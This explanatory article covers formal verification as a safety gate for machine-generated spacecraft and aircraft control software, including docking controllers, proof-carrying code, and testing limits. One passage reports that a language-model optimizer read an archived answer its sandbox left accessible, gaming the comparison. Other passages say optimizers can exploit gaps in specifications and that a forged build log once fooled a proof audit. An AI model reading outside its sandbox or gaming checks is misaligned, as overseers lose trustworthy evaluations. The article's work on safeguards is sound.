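# Formal methods as a safety gate for machine-generated aerospace control software

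## What machine-generated control software is and what it means to gate it

Control software is the program on board an aircraft or spacecraft that turns sensor readings into commands for engines, thrusters or control surfaces. Engineers used to write nearly all of it by hand, but code generators, numerical optimizers, learning algorithms and, most recently, language models now produce a growing share. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what software must do and proving that it does so. A formal gate allows a machine-generated controller to fly only if a separate program, the checker, has proved that the controller satisfies stated safety properties.

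### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the vehicle's state, and the software uses a rule called the control law to compute a command from the measurements. The thrusters or engines carry out the command, the vehicle responds, and the sensors measure again.

Spacecraft docking is a convenient example because a simple version can be worked out by hand. One spacecraft, the deputy, approaches another, the chief, and has to arrive slowly. Researchers usually impose a speed limit that falls as the deputy gets closer. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), the deputy must come within 10 m of the chief at no more than 0.2 m/s, and farther out the permitted speed rises in proportion to the distance. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), the deputy starts at rest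 100 to 150 m away, and arriving faster than 0.2 m/s counts as a crash. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) covers only the end of the approach. Its deputy starts a little over a metre away, the speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the target plus 0.5 m/s for each metre of distance, and the control loop runs once a second.

Suppose the deputy is at rest 1.2 m from the target, where the speed limit is 0.8 m/s. For simplicity, assume it moves in a straight line. The control law sets its acceleration towards the target to 0.2 times the distance minus 0.8 times the closing speed. The first measurement gives 1.2 m and 0 m/s, so the command is 0.24 m/s². After one second of that thrust, the deputy is 1.08 m away and closing at 0.24 m/s, so the command drops to 0.024 m/s². One second later, the distance is 0.83 m and the speed is 0.26 m/s, so the command becomes negative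 and the deputy begins to brake.

The multipliers 0.2 and 0.8 are the law's gains. With other gains, the same craft could approach too slowly, overshoot or arrive too fast. The full problem has two dimensions, and orbital motion curves the path, so the law must turn four measurements into two thrusts, which takes eight gains.

### What machines generate

The most conservative kind of generator translates a human design into code. Engineers choose the control law and its gains and draw the law as a diagram of blocks and connections in a modelling tool such as SCADE. A code generator then turns the diagram into source code. The generator runs on the ground, and only the code it produces runs in flight.

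An optimizer chooses the control law, or at least the numbers in it. The engineer fixes the law's form and a measure of merit, such as fuel or docking time, and the algorithm searches for a law that scores well. In Jain and colleagues' docking problem, each candidate has 24 numbers. Eight are the gains, and the other sixteen define its certificate, the data from which a checker can confirm a safety property. The methods they compared range from classical synthesis by convex optimization to evolutionary search, which perturbs the best candidates so far and keeps the improvements. Optimizers can also fill in decision tables, which list a command for each of many situations, so the onboard software only has to look up the right row. The search ends before the flight, and the onboard software uses the resulting short formula or table.

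Reinforcement learning produces a neural network that takes the measurements as input and outputs the command. A training program runs the network through many simulated approaches and adjusts its internal numbers to increase a reward. That reward can include a penalty for exceeding the speed limit. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, each step above the limit lowers the reward by 0.01 times the excess, which discourages speeding but does not prevent it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a series of such docking tasks in two and three dimensions, and a comparison of learned controllers with fuzzy control, an older technique built on graded rules.

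With this kind of generator, the network is trained on the ground and then runs on the vehicle as the controller. *LeLaR* (2025) claims the first successful in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller for pointing manoeuvres. The controller was trained entirely in simulation and then ran on InnoCube, a nanosatellite launched in January 2025.

Language models write code and plans. NASA reported that the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m on Mars on 8 and 10 December 2025, along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned on Earth. The models used orbital images and slope data to pick waypoints and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the rover's programming language. Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified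 more than 500,000 telemetry variables. This check used simulation rather than proof, but it came at the same point in the process as a formal gate would.

A language model can also replace the optimizer. Jain and colleagues use one to propose the 24 numbers, but it never writes or modifies controller code. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, let a language model edit the settings of a training script, run the script and read the result. They intend the resulting network to run on board, while the language model stays on the ground.

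So in most of this work, the generator finishes before the vehicle moves. Jain and colleagues, however, describe their earlier experiments in which language models flew spacecraft directly in the simulation game Kerbal Space Program. Qasem, Tiwari and Gurierrez (2023), in *Autonomous Satellite Docking via Adaptive Optimal Output Regulation*, propose an algorithm that learns the docking gains online from data, without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They demonstrate it only in simulation. When gains are learned online, a check on the ground has no finished control law to examine, so the check would have to cover the learning procedure or run on board each time the gains change.

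### Formal methods

NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Analysis Guidebook* describes formal methods as mathematical techniques for specifying and analytically verifying aerospace and avionics software. A specification must have a mathematically defined meaning before anyone can prove anything about it, and the analysis must then cover every case the model allows. According to *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), a proof shows only that a system is correct with respect to its specification and at the level of abstraction used to describe it. The families of methods below differ mainly in what they examine and how much work they leave to people.

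Model checking follows every transition from every state that a model can reach. It suits logic with a finite number of modes. Docking software, for example, might have the modes approach, hold and abort, and a rule that the craft never resumes an approach after an abort unless the ground commands it. If a transition breaks the rule, the model checker prints the sequence of steps that led to it. The main limitation is the number of states, which multiplies with each added variable. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Collins Aerospace used model checkers to automate peer review and test generation for crew alerting systems and flight controls.

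Theorem proving derives the property from axioms by explicit rules of inference, in a language that a program can check. One proof can cover infinitely many states, for instance every position within a metre of the target. However, a person, a template or a search program has to find the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean then verifies each step with a small core program, the kernel, so nobody has to trust the method that found the proof. *Software is infrastructure* describes a related practice at Airbus called "unit proof", in which theorem proving and model checking replaced traditional unit testing of safety-critical avionics code, beginning with the A400M, A380 and A350.

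Static analysis by abstract interpretation examines a program without running it, using ranges in place of single values. If the distance lies between 0 and 1.5 m, the permitted speed lies between 0.2 and 0.95 m/s, so a line that divides by the permitted speed can never divide by zero. The analyser carries these ranges through the whole program. They are often wider than the values that actually occur, so some of its warnings are false alarms. Airbus has used an analyser of this kind, Astrée, to establish that fly-by-wire control software is free of run-time errors.

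Satisfiability solving checks a property by searching for a violation of it. An engineer writes a single formula stating that the craft starts from a permitted state and later breaks the speed limit, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a violation, and if it proves that none exist, the property holds. Basic solvers handle variables that are true or false; SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the method to numbers, arrays and machine words. Other tools use these solvers too, such as bounded model checkers, which unroll a program for a fixed number of steps and pass the resulting formula to a solver. Rolls-Royce has used a bounded model checker for C to generate test cases for avionics software.

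One project can use several families of formal methods. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same dual-channel flight guidance system to show what evidence each can supply.

### The gate and its three outcomes

A gate needs at least three inputs: the candidate, the specification and the vehicle model. For docking, the candidate consists of the gains, the specification gives the speed limit and the starting states from which it must hold, and the model consists of the equations for how the deputy moves under thrust. Some checkers also require a certificate, which may describe a set of states that, according to the model, the deputy never leaves once inside. The checker then has to confirm that the deputy stays in the set, that the set contains every permitted starting state, and that no state in it breaks the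 speed limit. Finding such a set may take a long search, but checking it takes milliseconds on Jain and colleagues' docking problem. Only a candidate that passes the check can be the result of one of their runs.

The generator may supply both the candidate and the certificate, but engineers have to choose and review the specification and the vehicle model, because a checker takes them as given.

If a check ends with a proof, the candidate satisfies the specification in every case the model covers, including those nobody thought to simulate.

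It can also end with a counterexample. If the first gain in the law above were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the command from rest at 1.2 m would be 1.08 m/s². A second later the deputy would be 0.66 m from the target and moving at 1.08 m/s, where the limit is 0.53 m/s. That single path is enough to prove that the law can break the limit in the model, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

The check can also end undecided. The computer may run out of time or memory, the analysis may use ranges that are too coarse, or the search may find no certificate of the required form. Better tools make this rarer but cannot eliminate it in general, because no algorithm can settle every such question about every program. Jain and colleagues tested a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook controller that trades tracking error against thrust. Their procedure found no certificate for it, even though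 it broke no speed limit on any path they sampled. They write that such failures "do not establish that the controllers are unsafe".

A gate must nevertheless reject undecided candidates, because only controllers with a proof may fly. Some undecided candidates are safe, but the check does not show which. If the gate accepted them all, an unsafe controller could pass by being too complicated for the checker, and anyone could pass any controller by setting the checker's time limit to zero.

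"Refuted" and "undecided" therefore have the same effect on deployment. But a refuted candidate needs a change, while an undecided one may pass later unchanged, with more computing time or a better certificate.

### Sound and conservative checks

A checker is sound if it never passes a candidate that violates the specification. It is conservative if it rejects some safe candidates. Practical checkers are often both.

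A crude checker that ignores distance and enforces a limit of 0.2 m/s everywhere is sound, because the true limit is never below 0.2 m/s, so any law that satisfies the flat limit also satisfies the true one. It is also conservative. It rejects the law with gains 0.2 and 0.8, which reaches 0.26 m/s at 0.83 m from the target, where the true limit is about 0.61 m/s. Jain and colleagues use a check that is also conservative, but less so. They replace the speed limit with a polynomial condition that is easier to prove and that agrees with the limit at the target but is stricter everywhere else. At 1.2 m, for example, it allows about 0.63 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s.

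A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Unsoundness is the more serious fault, however, because an unsound checker can report a claim as proved when it has not been, and very small errors can make a checker unsound. Jain and colleagues found two such errors in their own pipeline, one of them in rounding. For one certificate, floating-point arithmetic gave a docking bound of 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic requires 10,001, so a checker that relied on the rounded result would have certified a deadline one step earlier than the certificate supports. They now recompute every reported bound in exact arithmetic, and none of the published bounds changed.

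The other fault was in the audit of the Lean proofs. The audit checked which axioms a proof used by reading the build log, the text that a proof file produces as it compiles. A command inside the file could print a forged report into that log, and the audit accepted a proof of "False" this way. Because any statement follows from a false one, the audit could have accepted any claim about any controller. The repaired audit queries Lean directly for the axioms behind each proof, and a standing test checks that it rejects a planted false axiom.

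## Why check every output instead of trusting the generator

A safety gate relies on the checker instead of the generator. Checkers can be wrong too, as the forged build log showed, so a gate is worthwhile only if a checker is much easier to get right than a generator.

To trust a language model to produce docking controllers without checking each one, engineers would need a proof that it never proposes unsafe gains, whatever the prompt. Nobody knows how to prove that about a network with billions of parameters, and the proof would no longer apply once the provider changed the model. When Jain and colleagues queried three commercial models, the providers returned an alias such as "gpt-6-astra" instead of the name of a dated snapshot. The researchers could therefore identify the models only by alias and by the dates of their calls, 13 to 27 September 2026.

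The output, such as the 24 numbers of a docking candidate, is far smaller than the program that produced it, and checking a certificate is easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A wrong pair fails that test no matter who proposed it, and a checker can likewise reject a bad certificate without information about its source. An unreliable generator wastes time because more of its candidates fail, but the checker still rejects the unsafe ones.

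### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour comes from the problem of running untrusted code inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a stray memory access can do great damage. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wrote network packet filters in hand-tuned assembly language. These small programs pick out the packets an application wants. Each filter came with a proof that it obeyed the kernel's safety rules. The proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further checks. The BSD Packet Filter, a rival system, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. According to Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the proved filters were ten times faster.

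In Necula's scheme, the recipient of the code publishes a safety policy that lists which operations are permitted and under what conditions. The producer must prove that the code obeys this policy. To find out what to prove, the producer runs a program called a verification condition generator, which turns the code into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy. The recipient runs the same program on the code it receives and checks that the supplied proof establishes the resulting formula, so a proof about some other program will not pass.

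Suppose an array z has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a program sets i to j + 3 and then reads z[i]. The read is safe if i lies between 0 and 9. The condition generator works backwards from the read and uses the assignment to replace i with j + 3, so the condition becomes that j + 3 lies between 0 and 9. If an earlier line lets the program continue only when j is between 0 and 6, the formula "if j is between 0 and 6, then j + 3 is between 0 and 9" is easy to prove. Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. The producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time execution reaches the start of the loop, and prove that every pass preserves it. The packet filters had no loops, so they needed no invariants.

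If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The recipient needs no signature from a trusted author, but must trust the policy and the software that validates proofs against it. Necula reports that a naive implementation of the proof checker's rules takes only a couple of pages of code.

Necula was less confident about producing the proofs. He called finding loop invariants very difficult in general and doubted that verifying finished code would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising for a compiler to generate the proof alongside the code, when the information about why each piece is safe is still available.

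### Certifying generated flight software

*Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* (Denney and Fischer, 2005) describes a NASA system that works in much this way. Its generator, AutoFilter, produces state estimation code, which estimates a vehicle's position, attitude and speed from noisy sensor readings for the control law to use. An engineer describes the vehicle's motion and sensors in equations. AutoFilter then assembles a C or C++ program, typically of 300 to 800 lines, from templates called schemas.

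Each schema contains a code fragment and the annotations needed to prove it safe, including loop invariants. An expert writes the invariant once, in the schema, and every generated program gets its own filled-in copy. A condition generator works backwards through the annotated program to produce logical formulas. A simplifier reduces these formulas, an automatic theorem prover tries to prove them, and a separate proof checker can then validate the proofs. The invariants must also be proved, so a wrong invariant makes a proof fail.

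Denney and Fischer therefore do not have to trust the two largest components, the code generator and the theorem prover. They list only the safety policy, the condition generator and the proof checker as trusted, and they kept the condition generator simple enough for a person to check by reading it. Strictly, the axioms that the prover may use also belong on the list.

The tests used two programs, both newly generated from the requirements of existing applications. One estimated the attitude of the Deep Space 1 probe by combining gyro and star tracker readings. The other came from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The tests covered four policies: the program must never read or write outside an array, it must give every variable a value before using it, certain matrices must be symmetric, and every sensor reading must contribute to the estimate.

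The array policy needed no annotations, and the prover settled its few conditions immediately. For the other policies, annotations made up 5 to 10% of the code, and there were as many as 865 conditions. The prover proved every initialization and symmetry condition, taking about a second each on average. Under the sensor policy, it could not prove one condition in each program. Denney and Fischer attribute this to the policy's conservative wording, not to a fault in the programs, but a person still had to work that out. Their system helps by linking each condition to the lines of code it came from.

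None of the four policies requires the estimate to be accurate. An engineer who entered the wrong equation for gyro drift could still get a program that passes all of them. Denney and Fischer chose these properties because earlier work had found that such violations make up most coding errors in aerospace, and because the properties are simple enough to prove automatically. Their results are good evidence that a gate can rule out common programming errors in generated code, but not that the vehicle would estimate its position accurately.

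### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

Engineers traditionally trust generated code because they have qualified the generator, which means collecting evidence once per version that it works correctly. Aviation has formal rules for this qualification. The most thorough way to qualify a generator is to prove it correct, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that CompCert took a "massive proof effort" but that avionics programmers can use it with no extra effort.

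Whether it takes less work to qualify the generator or check its output depends on how many programs each version produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that qualifying one version takes 2,000 hours. Setting up a policy and a checker takes 500 hours, and an engineer then spends one hour per program on conditions that the prover could not settle. Qualification takes less work once a version has produced more than 1,500 programs. Checking takes less work if the generator changes every few hundred programs, or at any volume if the check needs no human time, as with the docking candidates.

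Compilers suit qualification because they change slowly, many projects share them, and their outputs can be very large. They also have a clear specification, since the compiled program should behave as the source program does. A language model that proposes controller gains has no comparable specification. Nobody can state its correct output for every prompt, so the model cannot be qualified in this sense.

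A correct compiler preserves all the behaviour of the source program, including any unsafe behaviour. An output check covers only the properties in its policy, but it catches violations of them wherever they arose. A project can use both, checking the control law that a search produced and using a qualified tool to turn it into code.

### What optimization changes

A search keeps whichever candidate scores best in simulation, and a candidate can score well by exploiting something the simulation leaves out. The search can therefore favor errors that tests miss, whereas ordinary bugs have no particular tendency to evade tests. Suppose candidates are scored on docking time, so flying faster improves the score. The tests catch most candidates that break the speed limit, but a candidate that breaks it only from starting points that no test uses will pass and still benefit from its extra speed.

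In an invented example, a search produces 10,000 candidates, 100 of them unsafe. A test suite passes every safe candidate and catches 99% of the unsafe ones, so on average one unsafe candidate passes along with 9,900 safe ones. If engineers picked one of the candidates that passed at random, the chance that it was unsafe would be about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a test suite catches 99% of unsafe designs, and engineers deploy the highest-scoring candidate that passes it. If the candidates include 100 unsafe designs, and any unsafe design that passes outscores the safe ones, the engineers will deploy an unsafe design whenever the suite misses at least one. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce it to 1%, the suite would have to catch 99.99% of unsafe designs.

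It is extreme to assume that an unsafe survivor always scores best, but a smaller advantage still matters. If an unsafe survivor is 100 times as likely to come top as any particular safe candidate, the chance of deploying it is about 1%, which is 100 times the chance with a random choice. A longer search also raises the risk. With 100,000 candidates and the original suite, about ten unsafe ones survive on average, and at least one almost certainly does.

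A sound checker rejects unsafe candidates however well they score, so selection cannot favour them. But it checks safety against the specification and the vehicle model, and the search can exploit gaps in either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a strong optimizer.

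Jain and colleagues' results show that a certified score can partly reflect the modeller's choice of equations. In one of their problems, a spacecraft pursues a manoeuvring target. They first modelled the spacecraft's motion with Euler's method, which moves the craft at its old velocity for a whole time step. When they switched to equations that follow the motion exactly under constant thrust, the ranking of their best designs changed. This example concerns which design is better, not whether any is unsafe.

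In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues let a language model run the whole search, and one optimizer read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible. This spoiled the comparison between optimizers more than it threatened safety, since every final design still had to pass the check. However, a generator that can read files it shouldn't might also be able to change them, and the gate is useless if the generator can edit the checker. They conclude that isolating the generator must be part of the method.

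### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend output checking from control laws to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the docking gate, these are the vehicle model, the speed limit and the checker. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation or, failing that, an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

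"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models that engineers build by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, reach level 4 or 5 out of 5. A machine-checked proof reaches at least level 9 out of 10 for verifiers, and a program of a few hundred lines can check one. A handwritten rule for a single property, such as a docking speed limit, would reach only level 3 out of 7 for specifications. Control software therefore does well on this scale partly because engineers specify such narrow properties. The paper's other examples are far more ambitious and include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

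Dalrymple later launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had stopped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning, because Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. He also argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, that £18 million has moved to tools for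 modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA will not go ahead with a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, although first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure with physical systems. Aircraft and spacecraft flight dynamics appear in Ammann's thesis only in an appendix of possible applications. The programme is now less likely to produce evidence about flight control before it ends.

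### How far control software escapes the objection

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has achieved such guarantees for complex physical systems. Formal proofs have succeeded with programs and circuits, which follow exact rules, but drones and driverless cars do not come with proofs that they cannot crash. Critics add that many feared dangers from AI, such as a newly designed virus, have no adequate model, and that nobody could collect the data to initialise one.

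Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose narrower targets, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The case for the same strategy is stronger for control software. Its requirements are often limits on speed, distance or angle, and Dalrymple and colleagues say such specifications are routinely written in automated controller design. The physics involved is also better known than that of a human body.

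How well the physics of a vehicle's motion is known depends on the vehicle and what it is doing. For a spacecraft in the last metre of an approach, gravity and thrust account for most of the motion. The air around a wing close to stalling is much harder to model, and so is loose sand under a rover's wheels, which a proof about Perseverance's drives would have needed to model.

Even a good model can occasionally be wrong, and the risk builds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an illustrative ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.94% for a ten-minute docking at one step a second (600 steps), but only about 17% for a ten-hour flight at 50 steps a second (1.8 million steps). The real probability may be much higher, but the proof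 doesn't guarantee more than the bound.

Many modelling errors are also persistent. If a thruster delivers 10% more force than the model assumes, the model is wrong at every step. Proving the property for a range of thrusts addresses this, but it means rejecting more controllers. Jain and colleagues have proved similar results. Some of their docking and pursuit theorems allow for bounded measurement noise, and their pursuit theorem covers every manoeuvre that the target's thrust limit permits.

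The best evidence from a real aircraft comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Ammann, formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. The experiment shows that proofs about code can hold up on a working vehicle, but it did not test a proof about how the helicopter moves.

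The objection is weaker for control software, but it still partly applies. Engineers can write down the requirement and often a credible model, and a checker can determine whether the requirement follows from the model. But to find out whether a 10% allowance for thrust is wide enough, someone has to fire the thrusters and measure them.

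## What testing and simulation can show and what they miss

No proof can replace a physical test such as firing a thruster and measuring its force. Most of the evidence about flight software also comes from tests, in which engineers run the software in simulation or on real hardware and compare its behaviour with what they wanted. A test shows what happened in one run, and what it implies about untried runs depends on how the engineers chose the inputs.

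### Requirement-based tests and coverage

In requirement-based testing, an engineer writes inputs and an expected result for each requirement, then runs the software on those inputs. For the docking speed limit, one test might start the deputy at rest 1.2 m from the target and check its speed every second until it arrives. If the test passes, the software met the requirement from that starting point. It probably does so from 1.19 m as well, but the test does not show that.

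Engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, to judge whether they have written enough tests. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran. Decision coverage also requires every yes-or-no decision to produce both outcomes. For the most critical airborne code, the aviation standard DO-178C requires a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision often combines several conditions, and under MC/DC the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

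Take software that aborts a docking if the deputy is both near and fast, or if the ground commands it. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Near | Fast | Commanded | Abort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "near", tests 1 and 3 only in "fast", and tests 3 and 4 only in "commanded", and the outcome differs within each pair. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

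If a programmer wrote "near or fast" instead of "near and fast", tests 2 and 3 would both expose the mistake. Decision coverage alone could miss it, because it would be satisfied by testing the deputy once near and fast and once far and slow, which makes the decision true in one test and false in the other.

Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a wrong number. If the code uses a limit of 0.3 m/s instead of the correct 0.2 m/s, tests at 0.1 and 0.5 m/s still pass. Generated control laws consist largely of such numbers. The docking law is one line of arithmetic with no decisions, so a single test achieves full coverage by all three measures, whether the gain is the safe 0.2 or the unsafe 0.9. Neural networks have the same problem. InnoCube, the satellite that flew the *LeLaR* attitude controller, stores the trained numbers in a 105 kB file, separate from the code that evaluates the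 network. Test coverage of that code is therefore the same whether the network is good or bad.

Researchers at the University of York measure coverage of situations instead of code. Their SCALOFT method divides the conditions a drone may meet into a grid and tests some of the situations in it, because testing every combination is not feasible. They began with situations that are easier to simulate, which may not be the most dangerous.

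### Random simulation and the 3/n bound

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the approach thousands of times, each with a random starting position, thrust error and sensor noise, and records whether the deputy broke the speed limit. Because these conditions are chosen at random, engineers can draw statistical conclusions about runs they did not simulate.

Let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the limit. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, because any larger p would make n runs without a violation even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a violation, engineers can put p below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. One violation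 in the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

The bound holds only for the distributions the program draws from. If real thrusters vary more than the simulated ones, the true p may be higher.

It is also easy to run tests that are not independent of each other. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) evaluates teams of drones directed by language models to find incidents such as fires and oil spills. It reports 255 missions and measures whether the drones located the incident. If someone had also checked all 255 for unsafe behaviour and found none, the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour would be 1.2% per mission. That would still be too optimistic, because many of the missions reuse the same 30 maps, and missions flown on those maps cannot reveal a hazard that the maps don't contain.

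For a generated controller, the formula also requires new simulations that played no part in the search that selected it. Suppose a search tests 10,000 candidates in 1,000 simulations each, and every candidate has a 0.5% chance of failing any one simulation. About 67 candidates will pass all 1,000 by luck. If the formula is applied to those same simulations, it will put each of the 67 candidates' failure probability below 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%.

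### One failure in a billion hours

The 3/n bound is adequate for many purposes, but not for demonstrating the reliability that engineers expect of flight-critical software. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand units tested in parallel would still need 342 years, and any repair to the software would, strictly, restart the count.

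*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, is the classic statement of this argument. It uses an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

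Software does not wear out, so Butler and Finelli base its failure rate on the randomness of its inputs. Each input from the outside world has a small probability p of triggering a fault. If the software processes K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is close to 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ. At ten inputs per second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so p must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the target.

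The calculation assumes that p stays constant, that inputs trigger faults independently, that the test inputs resemble those of real operation and that the testers recognise every wrong output. Testing is even harder if p changes during a mission because, as Butler and Finelli note, the testers then have to estimate it separately for each stage.

Testers could try to shorten the test by extrapolating from the bugs already found. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

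Another approach is to write several versions of the software separately and have them vote. The calculated failure rate is then valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish this independence at such low failure rates.

A third way is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli saw little opportunity for this in flight control, but cheap computing has since made much more simulation possible. If 1,000 computers each simulated flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they would complete 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. However, the result would apply only to the simulated conditions. If the simulator left out a thruster fault, none of those hours would test the software's response to it. Tests on the flight computer cannot run nearly as fast. InnoCube's processor needs about 38 ms to evaluate the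 network, which it does once per second, so it could replay a flight at most 26 times faster than real time. At that rate, 342,000 years of flight would still take 13,000 years to test.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, yet recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

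A proof is not subject to the 3/n limit, but it does not give a figure of 10⁻⁹ for the aircraft, because the probability that the model is wrong is not known with anything close to that precision.

### Searching for failures

Random runs are unlikely to hit a rare failure, so search-based testing steers towards one. The engineer defines a score that measures how close a run came to violating the requirement. For docking, the score can be the smallest gap between the permitted and actual speed, with a negative score meaning a violation. Starting from rest at 1.2 m, the control law with gains 0.2 and 0.8 stays at least 0.2 m/s below the limit, so the run scores 0.2. With the first gain raised to 0.9, the gap after one second is −0.55 m/s, so the run violates the requirement. A search program changes the starting point slightly, keeps the change if the score falls, and repeats.

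A violation found by searching in simulation is as conclusive as a counterexample from a checker, if the simulation is accurate. A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. The 3/n bound does not apply, because each run depends on the one before and the runs are not sampled at random from real operation.

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) compares search-based testing with model checking on 11 models built in Simulink, a tool for designing and simulating control systems as block diagrams. A large aerospace company supplied the models; it had planted typical faults in them and did not reveal where. Nejati and colleagues do not name the company, but *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benchmark to Lockheed Martin.

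The models came with 92 requirements in plain English, which the researchers translated into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. For testing, they turned each formula into a score and ran a simple search of 150 steps, 30 times per requirement. For model checking, they used QVTrace, a commercial tool that translates the model and the requirement into a formula for an SMT solver. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes QVTrace.

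| Model | Requirements | Proved | Violations found by model checking | Violations found by testing | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Two tanks | 32 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Finite state machine | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Neural network | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Seven others | 34 | 15 | 14 | 18 | 1 |
| All | 92 | 41 | 23 | 40 | 11 |

Testing found every violation that model checking found and 17 more. It found no violation of 52 requirements, but its results alone could not show which of those requirements held. Model checking proved that 41 of them did, and the other 11 remained unresolved.

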